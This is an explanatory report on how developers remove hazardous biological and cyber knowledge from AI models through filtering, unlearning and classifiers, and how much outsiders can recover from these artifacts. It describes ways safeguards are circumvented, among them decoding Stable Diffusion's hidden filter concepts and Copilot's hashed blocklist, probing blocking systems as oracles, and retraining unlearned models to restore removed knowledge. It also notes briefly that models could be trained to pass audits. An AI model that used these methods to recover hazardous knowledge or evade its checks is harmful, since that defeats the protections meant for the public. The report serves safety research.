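# What Filters, Classifiers and Unlearned Models Reveal About Removed Hazardous Knowledge

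## How hazardous knowledge is removed from AI models and what the removal leaves behind

Large language models learn from large collections of text, a small part of which concerns biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, or breaking into computers. Developers can try to stop a model from passing this knowledge on in three ways. They can remove documents from the training data before training starts (data filtering), change a finished model so that it no longer shows the knowledge (unlearning), or leave the knowledge in place and block requests and answers while people use the model.

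In every case, a developer has to choose which topics, terms or documents to remove or block, and these form the target list. A removal artifact is anything the removal produces or leaves behind, such as a word list, a classifier, a changed model or a pattern of refusals. Target lists often rest on expert judgement about which knowledge is most dangerous, so anyone who could reconstruct one from the artifacts would learn something the experts might have preferred to keep private. How much they would learn depends on the kind of artifact and how closely they can inspect it.

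### Filtering the training data

Before training begins, a developer who filters needs a description of the target that a machine can apply to hundreds of millions of documents. The form that takes the least compute is a blocklist, a list of terms whose presence flags a document, request or answer. A safety classifier takes more compute to run. It scores text or images for hazardous content and flags anything that scores above a threshold.

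O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, used both a blocklist and a classifier. For the blocklist, they had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 biology papers, then searched every training document for those terms. About 92% of the documents had too few matches to need further checking and were kept. The rest could go on to the classifier, which the researchers had trained on about 198,000 documents, with experts labelling the biology. For the final stage of training, which uses a smaller and more specialised set of texts, they tried the blocklist with and without the classifier. The blocklist alone removed 9.36% of documents and the two together removed 4.96%, so the classifier classed nearly half of the documents the blocklist flagged as acceptable.

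Written rules can do part of the same job. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic built classifiers around a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about which content counts as harmful. They also compiled a list of named entities that called for extra caution. Adding the list to their best classifier brought no consistent gain, and they suggest that the classifier already caught most documents in which the names occur. If they are right, a developer could keep the list secret and still leave much of its content in the classifier.

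Filtering training data is common, but developers keep most of the details private. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, a paper from January 2026, reports that most frontier labs use basic data filtering. In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, calls the companies "incredibly secretive" about how they train. The same article quotes OpenAI's documentation for an open-weight model (a model whose parameters anyone can download and change), which mentions filtering "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". Readers can learn from that phrase which field was filtered, without examining the model or the filter.

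Precision and recall measure how well a filter picks out its target. Precision is the share of flagged items that belong to the target, and recall is the share of target items that the filter flags. Suppose a developer wants to keep croissant recipes out of a collection of 1,000 recipes, 50 of which are for croissants. If the filter flags 60 recipes and 40 of them are for croissants, its precision is 67% (40 of 60) and its recall is 80% (40 of 50). If the developer lowers the threshold until the filter flags 120 recipes, including 48 of the 50 for croissants, recall rises to 96% and precision falls to 40%.

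O'Brien and colleagues favoured high recall, accepting the loss of good text to limit misses. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) addresses that loss by filtering single tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of whole documents, which requires the developer to mark unwanted content in finer detail. Precision also affects how easily an outsider can work out the target. Someone who saw the 120 flagged recipes would find more brioche and puff pastry than croissants, and might misidentify the target.

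### Unlearning and the WMDP benchmark

Unlearning starts from a trained model, so the developer has to specify what to remove. The texts used for this are called the forget set, and a second collection, the retain set, represents what the model should keep. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, defines the aim formally as minimizing D(*p*ᵤ, *p\**), the distance between the outputs of the unlearned model, *p*ᵤ, and those of a model retrained from scratch without the forget set, *p\**. Retraining would achieve this exactly, but *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that it is often prohibitively expensive for today's models, so developers adjust the model they have. The artifacts left behind are the forget set, the changed model and, if anyone has kept a copy, the original.

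The usual test for hazardous knowledge is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a public set of multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). The version published at the ICML conference has 3,668 questions, while the Center for AI Safety's summary of the first release gives 4,157. Specialists wrote the questions by thinking through what an attacker would need to know, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one.

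The questions test proxy knowledge, which is closely related to hazardous knowledge but less dangerous, and which researchers use in its place. Li and colleagues sort knowledge into three levels of hazard.

- Green is general knowledge that a model should keep, such as what mitochondria do in a cell.
- Yellow is specialist knowledge that comes before, sits next to or forms a component of something dangerous. All the WMDP questions belong here.
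- Red is knowledge that would directly serve an attack.

The researchers hope that removing yellow knowledge will also remove red knowledge, the truly hazardous material, so that nobody has to write the red material down. The AI Safety Newsletter's *Measuring and Reducing Hazardous Knowledge in LLMs* explains that a collection of such material could leak or be stolen. For the same reason, the team left out questions that its experts judged too sensitive.

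The biology forget set consists of research papers, and the cybersecurity one of passages from public code repositories. For the retain set, Li and colleagues chose Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. O'Brien and colleagues drew their blocklist from the same biology forget set, which contains 24,453 papers. WMDP's forget set paired with Wikitext remains a standard test, and *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) uses it to compare a new method with older ones. Companies also use WMDP's questions to measure risk. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) reports running the 1,273 biology and 408 chemistry questions on an Amazon model.

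Each WMDP question offers four answers, so blind guessing scores about 25%, and results should be measured from that baseline. Chen and colleagues' filter lowered accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8%, which cut the model's margin above chance by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. Scores above chance also need careful interpretation, because O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right. They therefore ran their own tests on subsets that excluded the easily guessed questions.

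Li and colleagues published an unlearning method, RMU, along with the benchmark. RMU acts on the model's activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer as the model processes text. On text from the forget set, it pushes the activations in a random direction and enlarges them, so that later layers can do little with them. On text from the retain set, it keeps them near their original values. Applied to Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, RMU cut the biology score from 63.7% to 31.2% and the cybersecurity score from 44.0% to 28.2%, while the score on a test of general knowledge fell by one point. It also removed a good deal of introductory virology and computer security, which belong in the green category.

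Whether this counts as removal is open to dispute. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the unlearned model's activations to look for leftover knowledge, found barely more than chance, and concluded that RMU does more than hide the information. Ren and colleagues nonetheless file RMU among the methods that suppress knowledge without erasing its internal traces. (What happens when someone trains such a model further is a harder test, and a separate one.)

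### Blocking requests and answers

Safeguards that work while people use a model do not change what the model has learned. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says this of both classifiers and trained refusals.

The developer first writes a set of rules, called a constitution, that describes both harmful and harmless content. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the rules include harmless categories, such as explaining high-school chemistry, and harmful ones, such as acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model then uses the rules to generate examples for training the classifier. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) fixes its constitution before producing any training data, and requires each part to list the legitimate uses to protect, such as journalism or defensive security work, as well as the harm to block. The constitution behind *HaloGuard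 2.0* (2026), a classifier with open weights, has 46 policies, which branch into 490 categories and 2,940 subcategories. Although 17 of the policies cover harmless content, a constitution this detailed is close to being a target list.

Sometimes a government supplies the list of what to look for. After its staff had spent a year probing Anthropic's models, the US National Nuclear Security Administration gave the company a set of risk indicators, written at a classification level that allowed sharing. Anthropic used them to build a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons. On several hundred synthetic test prompts, the classifier had 94.8% recall and no false positives. In real traffic, when events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged people who were only discussing those events. The synthetic figures are therefore best read as an upper estimate of its performance.

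Newer systems screen conversations in stages. In Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a check that takes little compute examines the model's activations in every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. Over a month of use, the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries. Refusing fewer harmless requests is good for users, and it also makes a system's refusals follow its rules more closely.

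Developers also train the model itself to decline certain requests, which they must choose in advance. The artifact is the resulting pattern of refusals, which can differ between users. OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra describes separate boundaries for users under 18, so an adult and a minor who send the same question may encounter different limits.

### Four things an artifact might disclose

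People who worry about leaks from these artifacts can mean quite different things. The croissant filter again provides a harmless illustration.

- **A broad field.** The developer removed something to do with baking.
- **A specific topic.** It was croissants.
- **A particular document.** The recipe on a certain page of a certain cookbook was among the texts removed.
- **The working knowledge itself.** The outsider can now make croissants: the quantities, the temperatures, the order of the folds, and what to do when the butter breaks through the dough.

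As Bogen and colleagues explain, a developer can find a discrete text in a dataset and delete it before training. No single deletion removes general know-how, because a model assembles it from patterns across many texts. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) add in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that a model may rebuild a removed capability by combining harmless knowledge it has kept. Deleting a paper might therefore leave the related skill in the model, and an outsider who correctly identifies the deleted paper might gain no skill from it.

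Knowing the name of a topic is far from having working knowledge of it. Sharma and colleagues name three conditions that a model must meet to give a non-expert serious help with a weapon. Its information must be reliably accurate, since the non-expert cannot check it. It must help with the great majority of the questions that come up. Its answers must also be detailed and specific where general knowledge would not be enough. The name of a topic meets none of these conditions. The title of a document usually meets none either, though it can save a search if the document is public and contains the details. These conditions apply to non-experts, and the gap is narrower for a trained specialist who already has most of the skill and might get more out of a well-chosen topic name, particularly an obscure one.

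### Who can see what

Most people can use a model only by sending it queries. They see its answers and refusals, and some interfaces also return the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. They do not see its activations or the rules behind a refusal. They can query the model repeatedly, though the developer can monitor the queries. A system whose answers to queries disclose something it was meant to keep secret is called an oracle.

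The developer of an open-weight model cannot observe what people do with downloaded copies or recall them. Anyone with a copy can read the model's parameters and activations, query it without limit and train it further. The download does not include the screening that the developer runs on its own servers. Someone with an open-weight safety classifier has the same freedom, and can score as many texts as they like to look for its threshold.

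Someone who has the model from both before and after the removal can study the change most closely. They can ask both versions the same questions and subtract one set of parameters from the other to get the weight difference. Some such pairs are public. Li and colleagues started from models that anyone could download and released the unlearned versions. O'Brien and colleagues also released filtered and unfiltered models, but they trained each from scratch, so the parameters differ in many ways unrelated to particular deletions. The method in Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* could produce a cleaner pair, because it puts knowledge of each hazardous subject into its own removable module during training. With four modules, one training run yields 16 versions of the model, and any two differ only in which modules are present. Anthropic has not used the method in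 its production models.

Anyone who has the earlier version of a model already has the knowledge the developer later removed. Comparing it with the later version can only give them an indication of what the developer thought worth removing.

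## Three views on whether lists of removed knowledge should be secret

How much that indication matters depends on how useful a target list is to an outsider. Some writers would keep such lists secret because they tell an attacker where to look. Others would publish them so that outsiders can correct them. A third group thinks the list matters less than whether the model has really lost the knowledge.

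Few of these writers were thinking of lists of knowledge removed from AI models. The arguments for secrecy come mostly from people who screen orders for synthetic DNA, and those for openness from people who studied an image filter and political refusals. Some of these arguments apply to hazardous knowledge in AI models better than others.

### Secrecy: a list saves an attacker the search

An information hazard is a risk from spreading true information. In *Information hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) begins by observing that almost everyone favours spreading knowledge by default. Three of his types of hazard are relevant to target lists.

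- **Data hazard.** Specific data, such as a blueprint, create the risk.
- **Idea hazard.** The general idea is enough, because a suitably prepared person can work out the details.
- **Attention hazard.** Pointing to especially potent ideas raises the risk, even if the ideas are already known.

A target list usually contains little data, and every entry on it may be public, so it is mainly an attention hazard. Bostrom argues that there are countless ways to do harm, so an adversary faces "a vast search task". Anyone who singles out the most promising ways shortens that search.

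A harmless example shows how much time a shortlist can save. A cook in the mountains knows that exactly one of 1,000 croissant recipes rises properly at high altitude, and needs a day to test each. Testing them in random order takes about 500 days on average. An expert's shortlist of 20 that includes the right recipe cuts that to about 10 days. A less careful list of 200 that also includes it cuts the time to about 100 days, a fifth of the original. The saving is only this large if testing is slow and the cook can already bake.

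The most developed argument for a secret list comes from DNA synthesis, where companies make DNA to order and many of them check orders for dangerous sequences. SecureDNA, a free screening system, aims to do this without disclosing the orders or the list. An early outline of the project, Secure DNA's *Securing Global Biotechnology*, argues that many thousands of people have the skills to build a hazardous agent, "but only if they know what to make" and can get a physical copy. In Asterisk's *How to Prevent the Next Pandemic*, Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist who helped design the system, estimates that at least 30,000 people could assemble an influenza virus from scratch, which would make knowledge of what to build scarcer than the skill to build it.

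Companies that screen with a public list cannot block a newly discovered threat until it is on the list, and adding it tells the world that experts take it seriously. In *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2024) say that "by design, no one" should know the full list. They want to avoid making "emerging future threats credible" by listing them publicly. They compare the problem with printers that refuse to copy banknotes. A criminal gains nothing dangerous from the specifications inside such a printer, whereas a database of biological threats is dangerous in itself. They add that leaked screening criteria would help people evade the screening.

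In *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, Esvelt (2018) extends the argument to information that is already public. Citations of public hazards together bring dangerous details within everyone's reach, even though each one seems almost harmless. Esvelt calls this a "tragedy of the commons", and therefore deliberately cites nothing where the essay describes what anyone can find online. In an interview for MIT News' *Taming “information hazards” in synthetic biology research*, Esvelt concludes that a database of hazards "must be useless if stolen".

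All of this concerns DNA, and applying it to AI models requires at least two more premises. One is that an entry on the list brings someone close to being able to cause harm. An entry in a DNA database corresponds to a physical thing that a skilled person might try to obtain, whereas an entry on an AI developer's target list is more often a term, a topic or the title of a paper, which is far from working knowledge.

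The other premise is that the list contains something an attacker could not easily find. This was not yet true even of SecureDNA when Baum and colleagues described it. Every entry in its database was a publicly known hazard, and secrecy was meant to protect entries that experts might add later. The argument is therefore strongest for lists that include threats or expert judgements that have not been published.

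Esvelt does not favour secrecy everywhere either. Esvelt and colleagues published their work on gene drive, a way of spreading engineered changes through wild populations, after experts from several fields agreed that it would be hard to misuse. Esvelt argues that such research should be open because it would alter ecosystems that other people share. This leaves the problem of deciding which research should be secret and which should be open.

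### The test of potency and counterfactual rarity

Aird (2020), in a post also called *Information hazards* for the research group Convergence Analysis, proposes a quick two-part test for information about advanced technologies or catastrophic risks. The first part, potency, is how many people the information could affect, how strongly and for how long. The second, counterfactual rarity, is high when few people already have the information and few would soon come across it anyway. It tends to be higher when the information takes specialist knowledge to reach, is counterintuitive, or people have little incentive to look for it.

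Under the post's test, people can share information without worrying if its potency is low. If potency is high and rarity is low, hiding the information achieves little, and effort should go into making it harder to use. The post's example is the fact that nuclear weapons are possible. Everybody knows this, so controlling nuclear materials does more good than trying to conceal the fact. If potency and rarity are both high, people should think hard about whether to develop or share the information.

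For target lists, the answer depends on how detailed the entry is. A heading such as "biological weapons" is potent but not at all rare, since AI companies announce that they guard against them. An obscure technique that only a few specialists would connect with a weapon might score high on both potency and rarity. A published paper is harder to score because its contents are public, but the judgement that it matters more than thousands of similar papers could be rare. A list can therefore be much rarer than anything on it, and scoring its entries one at a time will miss this.

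The test is also hard to reconcile with Esvelt's argument about citations. It treats widely available information as too well known to keep secret, while Esvelt thinks each further mention still does some damage. The disagreement is probably about information that is neither common knowledge nor hard to find. Repeating that nuclear weapons exist helps almost nobody, but material scattered across public technical journals becomes easier to use when someone collects it.

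Convergence Analysis suggests options between publishing information and keeping it secret, such as sharing it with selected people or sharing only part of it. If only part is shared, it advises checking whether others could reconstruct the rest. A developer who releases a classifier but keeps the word list private has to consider whether people could reconstruct the list from the classifier. The WMDP biology forget set is an example of sharing with selected people. O'Brien and colleagues note that it is available to people who register, and that researchers can apply for access.

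The post presents its test as a rule of thumb for individuals and says organisations will probably need a modified version. The test is also harder to apply to a secret list, because only someone who has read the list can judge its potency and rarity. Everyone else has to take the developer's word that it deserves to be secret.

### Openness: hidden lists go wrong unseen

Advocates of openness put little trust in developers' assurances about secret lists. Their standard example is Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose developers published the code of its safety filter but disguised the concepts it blocked. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked out the concepts and found that the filter looked for sexual content and ignored violence. Because this was not documented, people building applications on the model could not judge whether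 the filter suited their users or know that they should add a stronger one.

Rando and colleagues conclude more generally that "Security by obscurity is rarely warranted". They appeal to a computer security principle, dating back to the nineteenth-century cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, that a system should stay secure even if an opponent knows how it works. A safeguard that relies on nobody finding the list fails when somebody does, and the developers may not notice. Open documentation lets outsiders find mistakes and suggest repairs. Rando and colleagues also want developers to publish regularly updated accounts of a filter's known failures, as the software industry does for security flaws. They warn that a hidden list can be used for censorship, since users cannot see what else a developer has added to it.

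Political refusals illustrate that last worry. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) argue that people increasingly get information from language models, so undisclosed restrictions can shape public debate. Users, researchers and policymakers should therefore be able to see which subjects a model avoids. Fixed tests will not reveal these subjects, because they cover only failures somebody anticipated. Rager and colleagues found political refusals in a version of a model that its developer had advertised as free of censorship, so even a developer can be wrong about its own model's restrictions.

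The same complaint applies to hazardous knowledge. Developers who announce that they filter training data keep most of the details private, and O'Brien and colleagues found that none had explained precisely how they measured success. Even Esvelt, who wants the contents of hazard databases kept private, objects in the MIT News interview that outsiders cannot verify that members of the main DNA synthesis consortium screen orders, "or that they screen for the right things."

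Advocates of openness mostly assume that publishing a list does little damage, which is reasonable for the lists they studied. Stable Diffusion's developers said they had disguised the concepts to limit users' exposure to explicit content. Rando and colleagues accept this as a valid reason but think the drawbacks of secrecy outweigh it. Nobody learns to do harm from a list of words for nudity or forbidden political subjects, but someone might from a list of neglected routes to a weapon. Rager and colleagues found that the models they compared refused much the same requests about illegal activities but differed sharply on politics. If that pattern is general, the public learns most from disclosure in areas such as politics, where disclosure is also safest.

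Kerckhoffs's principle allows some secrecy, since a well-designed cipher has a public method and a secret key. It is debatable whether a target list is more like the method or the key. Like a key, the list can stay private while everyone examines the rest of the system. The SecureDNA team plans to work this way, and recommends publishing its code and paying people who find ways to break it, before anyone trusts the system with sensitive data. But a leaked list is much harder to replace than a key, which a developer can reissue in minutes, because people will still know which topics experts fear most. This strengthens the case both for keeping the list secret and for not relying on its secrecy.

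Much of the benefit of openness may not require publishing the full list. A one-line statement that the filter covered only sexual content would have alerted application developers to the gap that Rando and colleagues found. But it would not have helped people who thought the filter was blocking innocent pictures, because correcting those errors requires access to particular entries or decisions.

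A complete record of refusals would not be enough to determine what is on the list either. Rager and colleagues caution that a refusal may come from deliberate training or from a model generalising too far, and that nobody can tell which without the training data. They also concede that developers could use published auditing methods to train models to pass the audits, but they published because they judged public awareness to be worth the risk.

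### Depth: the list matters less than whether the knowledge is gone

Advocates of secrecy and of openness both focus on the list, whether to protect it or to correct it. Researchers who test unlearning tend to worry instead that the knowledge may still be in the model. If it is, an attacker might recover it directly, and keeping the list secret would protect very little.

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) distinguishes removing information from making it harder to reach. Under its strict definition, if unlearning has removed the fact that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, the model's parameters should look just as they would have if the true answer had been 1949, apart from the ordinary randomness of training. In symbols, *I*(*U*(*θ*); *Y*) = 0, where *Y* is the correct answer, *θ* is the parameters before unlearning,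 and *U*(*θ*) is the parameters after it. *I* is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity helps to predict another, so a value of zero means that even a perfect reading of the parameters would not help to predict the answer.

The methods they tested fell far short of this. When they retrained unlearned models on some of the removed facts, the models regained at least 88% of their original accuracy on other facts that could not be guessed from the first set.

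Filtering the training data looks better on this measure, because a model that never learned something has no hidden knowledge of it. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models resisted long retraining on the missing subject, but could still use the knowledge when someone supplied it in the prompt. They point out that a person with a search tool could read the same material without the model, so the model may add little in such cases. They also see an advantage for companies that keep their models' parameters private, because these companies could give only trusted users access to a separate store of sensitive knowledge.

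That finding complicates the claim that the list hardly matters. If the model has lost knowledge that public documents still contain, someone who knows which documents are important has part of what the model no longer provides. Removing the knowledge successfully could therefore make the list more valuable.

Another argument on this side is that no list can accurately define hazardous knowledge, because such knowledge has no clear boundary. Bogen and colleagues illustrate this with an example from copyright, the character Spiderman. A developer who deletes every copyrighted picture of him may still leave in photographs of people in Halloween costumes, but also deleting comic books, spiders and everything red and blue would remove far more than Spiderman. They think such lines are particularly hard to draw for AI safety, where the same piece of biology may serve both medicine and weapons.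 Someone who obtained a target list would therefore have only the developer's rough compromises, which miss some hazardous material and include a great deal that is harmless.

Rough lists can still be useful. In the croissant example, the sloppy list of 200 recipes cut the search by four-fifths. A list that is vague about borderline cases may also be precise about the central ones, especially if its compilers ranked the entries or gave some of them stricter rules. Bogen and colleagues also point out that an output filter has to recognise Spiderman to block him. Even if the model has lost the knowledge, the system around it may have to keep some.

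Deeb and Roger acknowledge that complete removal may be a stricter standard than developers need, since safety may require only that information be hard enough to reach. They prefer the stricter standard because it is difficult to measure how hard information is to reach, and people have overestimated this before. Their test cannot prove that information is gone. It suits separate facts and does not cover skills such as programming, which are closer to what an attacker would want. They recommend that researchers release their unlearned models and code so that others can try to recover the information. Outsiders might also use these releases to infer a list of the targeted knowledge.

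### The questions that divide the three views

Most of the disagreement comes down to three factual questions.

The value of secrecy depends partly on how much of a list outsiders can recover. If they can reconstruct most of it from a classifier or a pattern of refusals, secrecy offers little protection, yet errors in the list still go unseen and the developer still loses trust. If they can recover only broad headings, the specific entries that matter may stay secret. Stable Diffusion's filter had 17 main concepts, all easy to guess, so recovering them is weak evidence that outsiders could recover a list with thousands of specialised entries.

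Esvelt and the SecureDNA team can reasonably assume that having a list of hazardous DNA sequences nearly brings back the knowledge, because a sequence is close to being the hazard. How much an AI target list would help an attacker depends on how much of the work is choosing a topic and how much is mastering it. A list that helps less is safer to publish. The risk also depends on whether the original model still contains the knowledge in a form that further training can restore, because an attacker who can restore it may not need the list.

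If trusted outsiders could check a secret list, they could catch many of the errors that worry Rando and colleagues without publicizing its contents. DNA screening offers some encouragement, since outside researchers published an *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (2025) while the system's database remained private. Inspecting a system's design can help show that it really screens orders and protects its data, but this addresses only half of Esvelt's complaint about the DNA companies. The other half was about whether they screen for the right things, which nobody can judge without being allowed to see the entries.

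## How much filters and classifiers reveal about their targets

How much of a target list outsiders can recover depends first on whether the list is included in the product, in disguised form, or stays on the operator's machines, where outsiders can only query the filter. The best-documented cases concern offensive words, explicit images and web pages. None involves hazardous knowledge in an AI model, but they show how target lists leak and what effect the leaks have.

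### Lists that ship inside a product

GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code to programmers, came with a list of 1,170 words that stopped it from responding. The words were stored as hashes, random-looking strings of characters that there is no practical way to turn back into text directly. In 2021 Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a computer scientist at New York University, found the hashes and worked out what they stood for. According to NYU's *Banned*, the list held offensive terms but also "Israel", "Palestine", "communist", "liberal" and "socialist". Dolan-Gavitt described it as "really just a list of bad words", and thought some entries were there more to save the company from embarrassment than to protect users.

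Every word on the list was in ordinary use, so decoding it disclosed only which words the company judged risky. The disclosure seems to have changed little in the product. In *Copilot stops working on gender related subjects*, an undated discussion thread on GitHub, users who already know about the banned words complain that Copilot still stops working on code containing "gender" or "sex". One of them works in the fashion industry, where such categories are a routine part of the data. The decoded list did let users explain why the tool stopped, which its documentation did not tell them.

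Stable Diffusion's developers disguised the targets of its safety filter differently. The filter uses CLIP, a model that converts pictures and phrases into lists of numbers (embeddings) and gives a picture and its caption similar ones. It blacks out any new picture whose embedding is too close to one of 17 stored embeddings, which the developers computed from unpublished phrases. In 2022 Rando and colleagues recovered 15 of the 17 phrases exactly and found near-perfect matches for the other two. All 17 concerned sex or nudity, which is why the filter did not block violence.

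They also decoded three "special care" concepts, all depictions of children. When a picture resembles one of these, the filter becomes stricter about the other 17 concepts. Decoding the list therefore revealed some of the developers' priorities as well as the concepts on it.

After the paper came out, Rando and colleagues learned that the concepts were already listed in plain text in a public code repository belonging to LAION, an organisation that works on open AI datasets. Nothing linked to the repository, and the developers had not mentioned it when someone asked them directly what the hidden concepts were. The list confirmed that the decoding was right, though it includes five special concepts and the filter uses only three.

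The developers acknowledged that the filter was far from perfect. The larger effect was probably on people building applications with the model, who now knew they would have to deal with violent pictures themselves. Rando and colleagues also published a tool that shows which concepts a blocked picture matched, so disguising the concepts no longer kept much secret.

### Why hashing does little for guessable entries

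A hash function always gives the same output for the same input, according to the legal publisher JD Supra's summary of a US Federal Trade Commission post. Anyone who guesses an entry can therefore hash the guess and look for a match.

Suppose a recipe app refuses to discuss 50 pastries and stores their names as hashes. If all the cookbooks in print contain 5,000 pastry names, a laptop can hash every one in under a second, and each match reveals a name on the app's list. A stronger hash function would not help much, because there are so few plausible names to try. Choosing among 5,000 equally likely names involves only about 12 bits of uncertainty (log₂ 5,000 ≈ 12.3), compared with 128 bits for a randomly chosen 128-bit key, which has too many possible values for anyone to try them all.

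Rando and colleagues make the same argument about Stable Diffusion. CLIP was not designed to conceal anything, but they point out that even a proper cryptographic hash would have failed, because so few concepts are plausible candidates for such a filter. Hashed personal data has the same problem, as the FTC's *No, hashing still doesn't make your data anonymous* (2024) states in its title. JD Supra reports that in the case of BetterHelp, an online therapy company, the recipient of hashed email addresses could undo the hashing.

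Obscurity does not save an entry if it is a single word, since a dictionary contains the rare words along with the common ones. Hashing works better for something that nobody would think of trying, such as a pastry that the baker invented and never wrote about. On a list of hazards, it would give an unpublished finding much more protection than a textbook term. But a developer who relies on this has to predict what strangers will think of, and has to keep being right as more of the science gets published. (Some cryptographic designs avoid the problem by not letting outsiders check guesses on their own.)

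### Filters that outsiders can only query

If the list stays on the operator's server, nobody can test guesses against it in private. But the system must still act on the list, and its actions may be visible.

In 2004 the British internet provider BT began blocking web pages that the Internet Watch Foundation, a hotline for reporting illegal material, had identified as containing indecent images of children. The system, known as CleanFeed, first diverted all web traffic bound for a suspect address, then compared each diverted request with the foundation's list of exact pages, which BT apparently held as hashes. Clayton's *Failures in a Hybrid Content Blocking System* (2005) showed that a customer could detect the diversion. Clayton called the system an oracle because the diversion revealed which addresses were suspect, even if the list of pages was hashed.

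Clayton tested a block of 256 addresses at one hosting company and found that BT was diverting 17 of them. A public directory recorded 91 websites at nine of these addresses and none at the other eight. These results were less precise than the foundation's list, because one address can host dozens of sites and perhaps only a few pages on one of them were illegal. The leak was still serious, because the names of such sites are a poor guide to their content. The foundation's verdict was therefore more useful to a person looking for illegal material than a list of names would have been.

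Clayton could test little else. Trying to get past the block would have been a crime, and Clayton could not get permission to have a harmless test page put on the list. That left experiments on the system to people who supplied or wanted the material, and they were unlikely to report their results.

A few days after Clayton presented the paper, Brightview, another British company with a similar system, announced that it had fixed the same weakness. Clayton replied that the fix stopped only the exact method in the paper, and showed that outsiders could still tell which traffic was being diverted. He concluded that, in general, an operator can make this kind of discovery as laborious as it likes but cannot rule it out. The easiest remedy was to watch the logs for customers who were probing the system and disconnect them, but this does not work for a classifier that people can download.

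Citizen Lab's *Apple Engraving Censorship Explained* (2021) gives a better idea of how much of a word list people can recover through queries alone. To find out which words Apple would refuse to engrave on its products in six regions, the research group automatically tested Apple's online store with hundreds of thousands of keywords it already had from earlier censorship studies. It used the refusals to infer 1,105 filtering rules, most of which applied in mainland China.

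Citizen Lab warns that the 1,105 Apple rules it found cannot be the complete list, since it could only discover rules that its own keywords triggered. Someone decoding Copilot's hashes knew that there were 1,170 entries and could count how many were left to decode, but nobody outside Apple could tell whether Citizen Lab had found nearly all of the rules or a small part of them.

The stock of old keywords mattered a great deal because some entries would probably have been very hard to guess. Apple was blocking ten names with the surname Zhang, most of no clear political significance, and Citizen Lab found the same names on a list used to censor a Chinese company's products. Citizen Lab concluded that Apple had taken many of its Chinese entries from other sources without much thought and did not fully understand what it was censoring. If so, recovering an entry may reveal very little about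 what the company intended.

### What a learned classifier contains

Copilot and Apple both used lists, which had a definite number of entries to find. A learned classifier has parameters instead of a list, and training adjusts them until texts like the hazardous examples score high and other texts score low. Even someone who has the whole classifier cannot simply read those parameters to learn which topics its developer had in mind.

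Suppose a baker trains a classifier on croissant recipes. It will probably flag recipes for pain au chocolat too, since the dough is the same. An outsider who sees both flagged cannot tell whether the baker wanted to exclude both or only one. They could tell from a blocklist, because pain au chocolat would either be on it or not.

The boundary also depends on the threshold, which is set separately from the classifier. O'Brien and colleagues used the same classifier with two thresholds to check documents that their blocklist had flagged. A threshold of 0.0105 removed 4.96% of the documents intended for the final stage of training, and a threshold of 0.5 removed 2.02%. That collection held about 89 million documents, so about 2.6 million were removed at the lower threshold but kept at the higher one. Someone who had only the classifier could not tell whether the developer had removed those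 documents.

Stable Diffusion's filter combined a learned model, CLIP, with targets stored as 17 separate embeddings, which helps to explain why it was so easy to decode. Anyone guessing a phrase could check whether its embedding matched one of the 17. If the developers had trained one classifier on thousands of explicit pictures, there would have been no phrases to recover. People could still have noticed that violent pictures got through, so a classifier's larger gaps may be easy to find even when its developer's list is fairly well hidden.

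Individual flags can also mislead. Rando and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for pictures of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, and the filter blocked 8 of 15 attempts, although none was explicit. It blocked nothing when they substituted Joe Biden, Penelope Cruz or an unnamed man or woman. CLIP happened to place pictures of Trump near one of the hidden concepts. Without the decoded list, an outsider might reasonably have concluded that the developers were protecting a politician.

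A classifier can reveal more than a list in one respect. It gives a result for any text, including texts its developer never considered, and someone who can see the scores can compare them. But the score measures how closely a text resembles the training examples. The croissant recipe with the highest score would be the most typical one, not necessarily the one that makes the best croissants.

### How much one flag is worth

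O'Brien and colleagues published enough figures to estimate what an outsider could learn from a single flag. Their blocklist has 6,178 terms and flags any document that contains at least two of them.

They first tested the blocklist on scientific papers that were already labelled, and on versions of those papers that a language model had rewritten as lectures, articles and exams. It caught 98.02% of the on-target documents, with a precision of 58.28%. Going by their counts, about 43% of the test documents were on target, so a flag raised the chance that a document was on target only from 43% to 58%. When they added ordinary web pages to the test, about 36% of the documents were on target and precision fell to 44.02%.

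Neither test resembles the web as a whole. The first is full of specialist texts that are hard to tell apart, and the blocklist had already flagged every web page in the second. Adding those pages could not have lowered recall, so the 98% figure is best read as a result about scientific papers. The pages do indicate how often a flag on an ordinary web page is correct. A language model judged about 75,000 of them, and the published counts imply that it found about 11% to be on target and the rest to be false positives.

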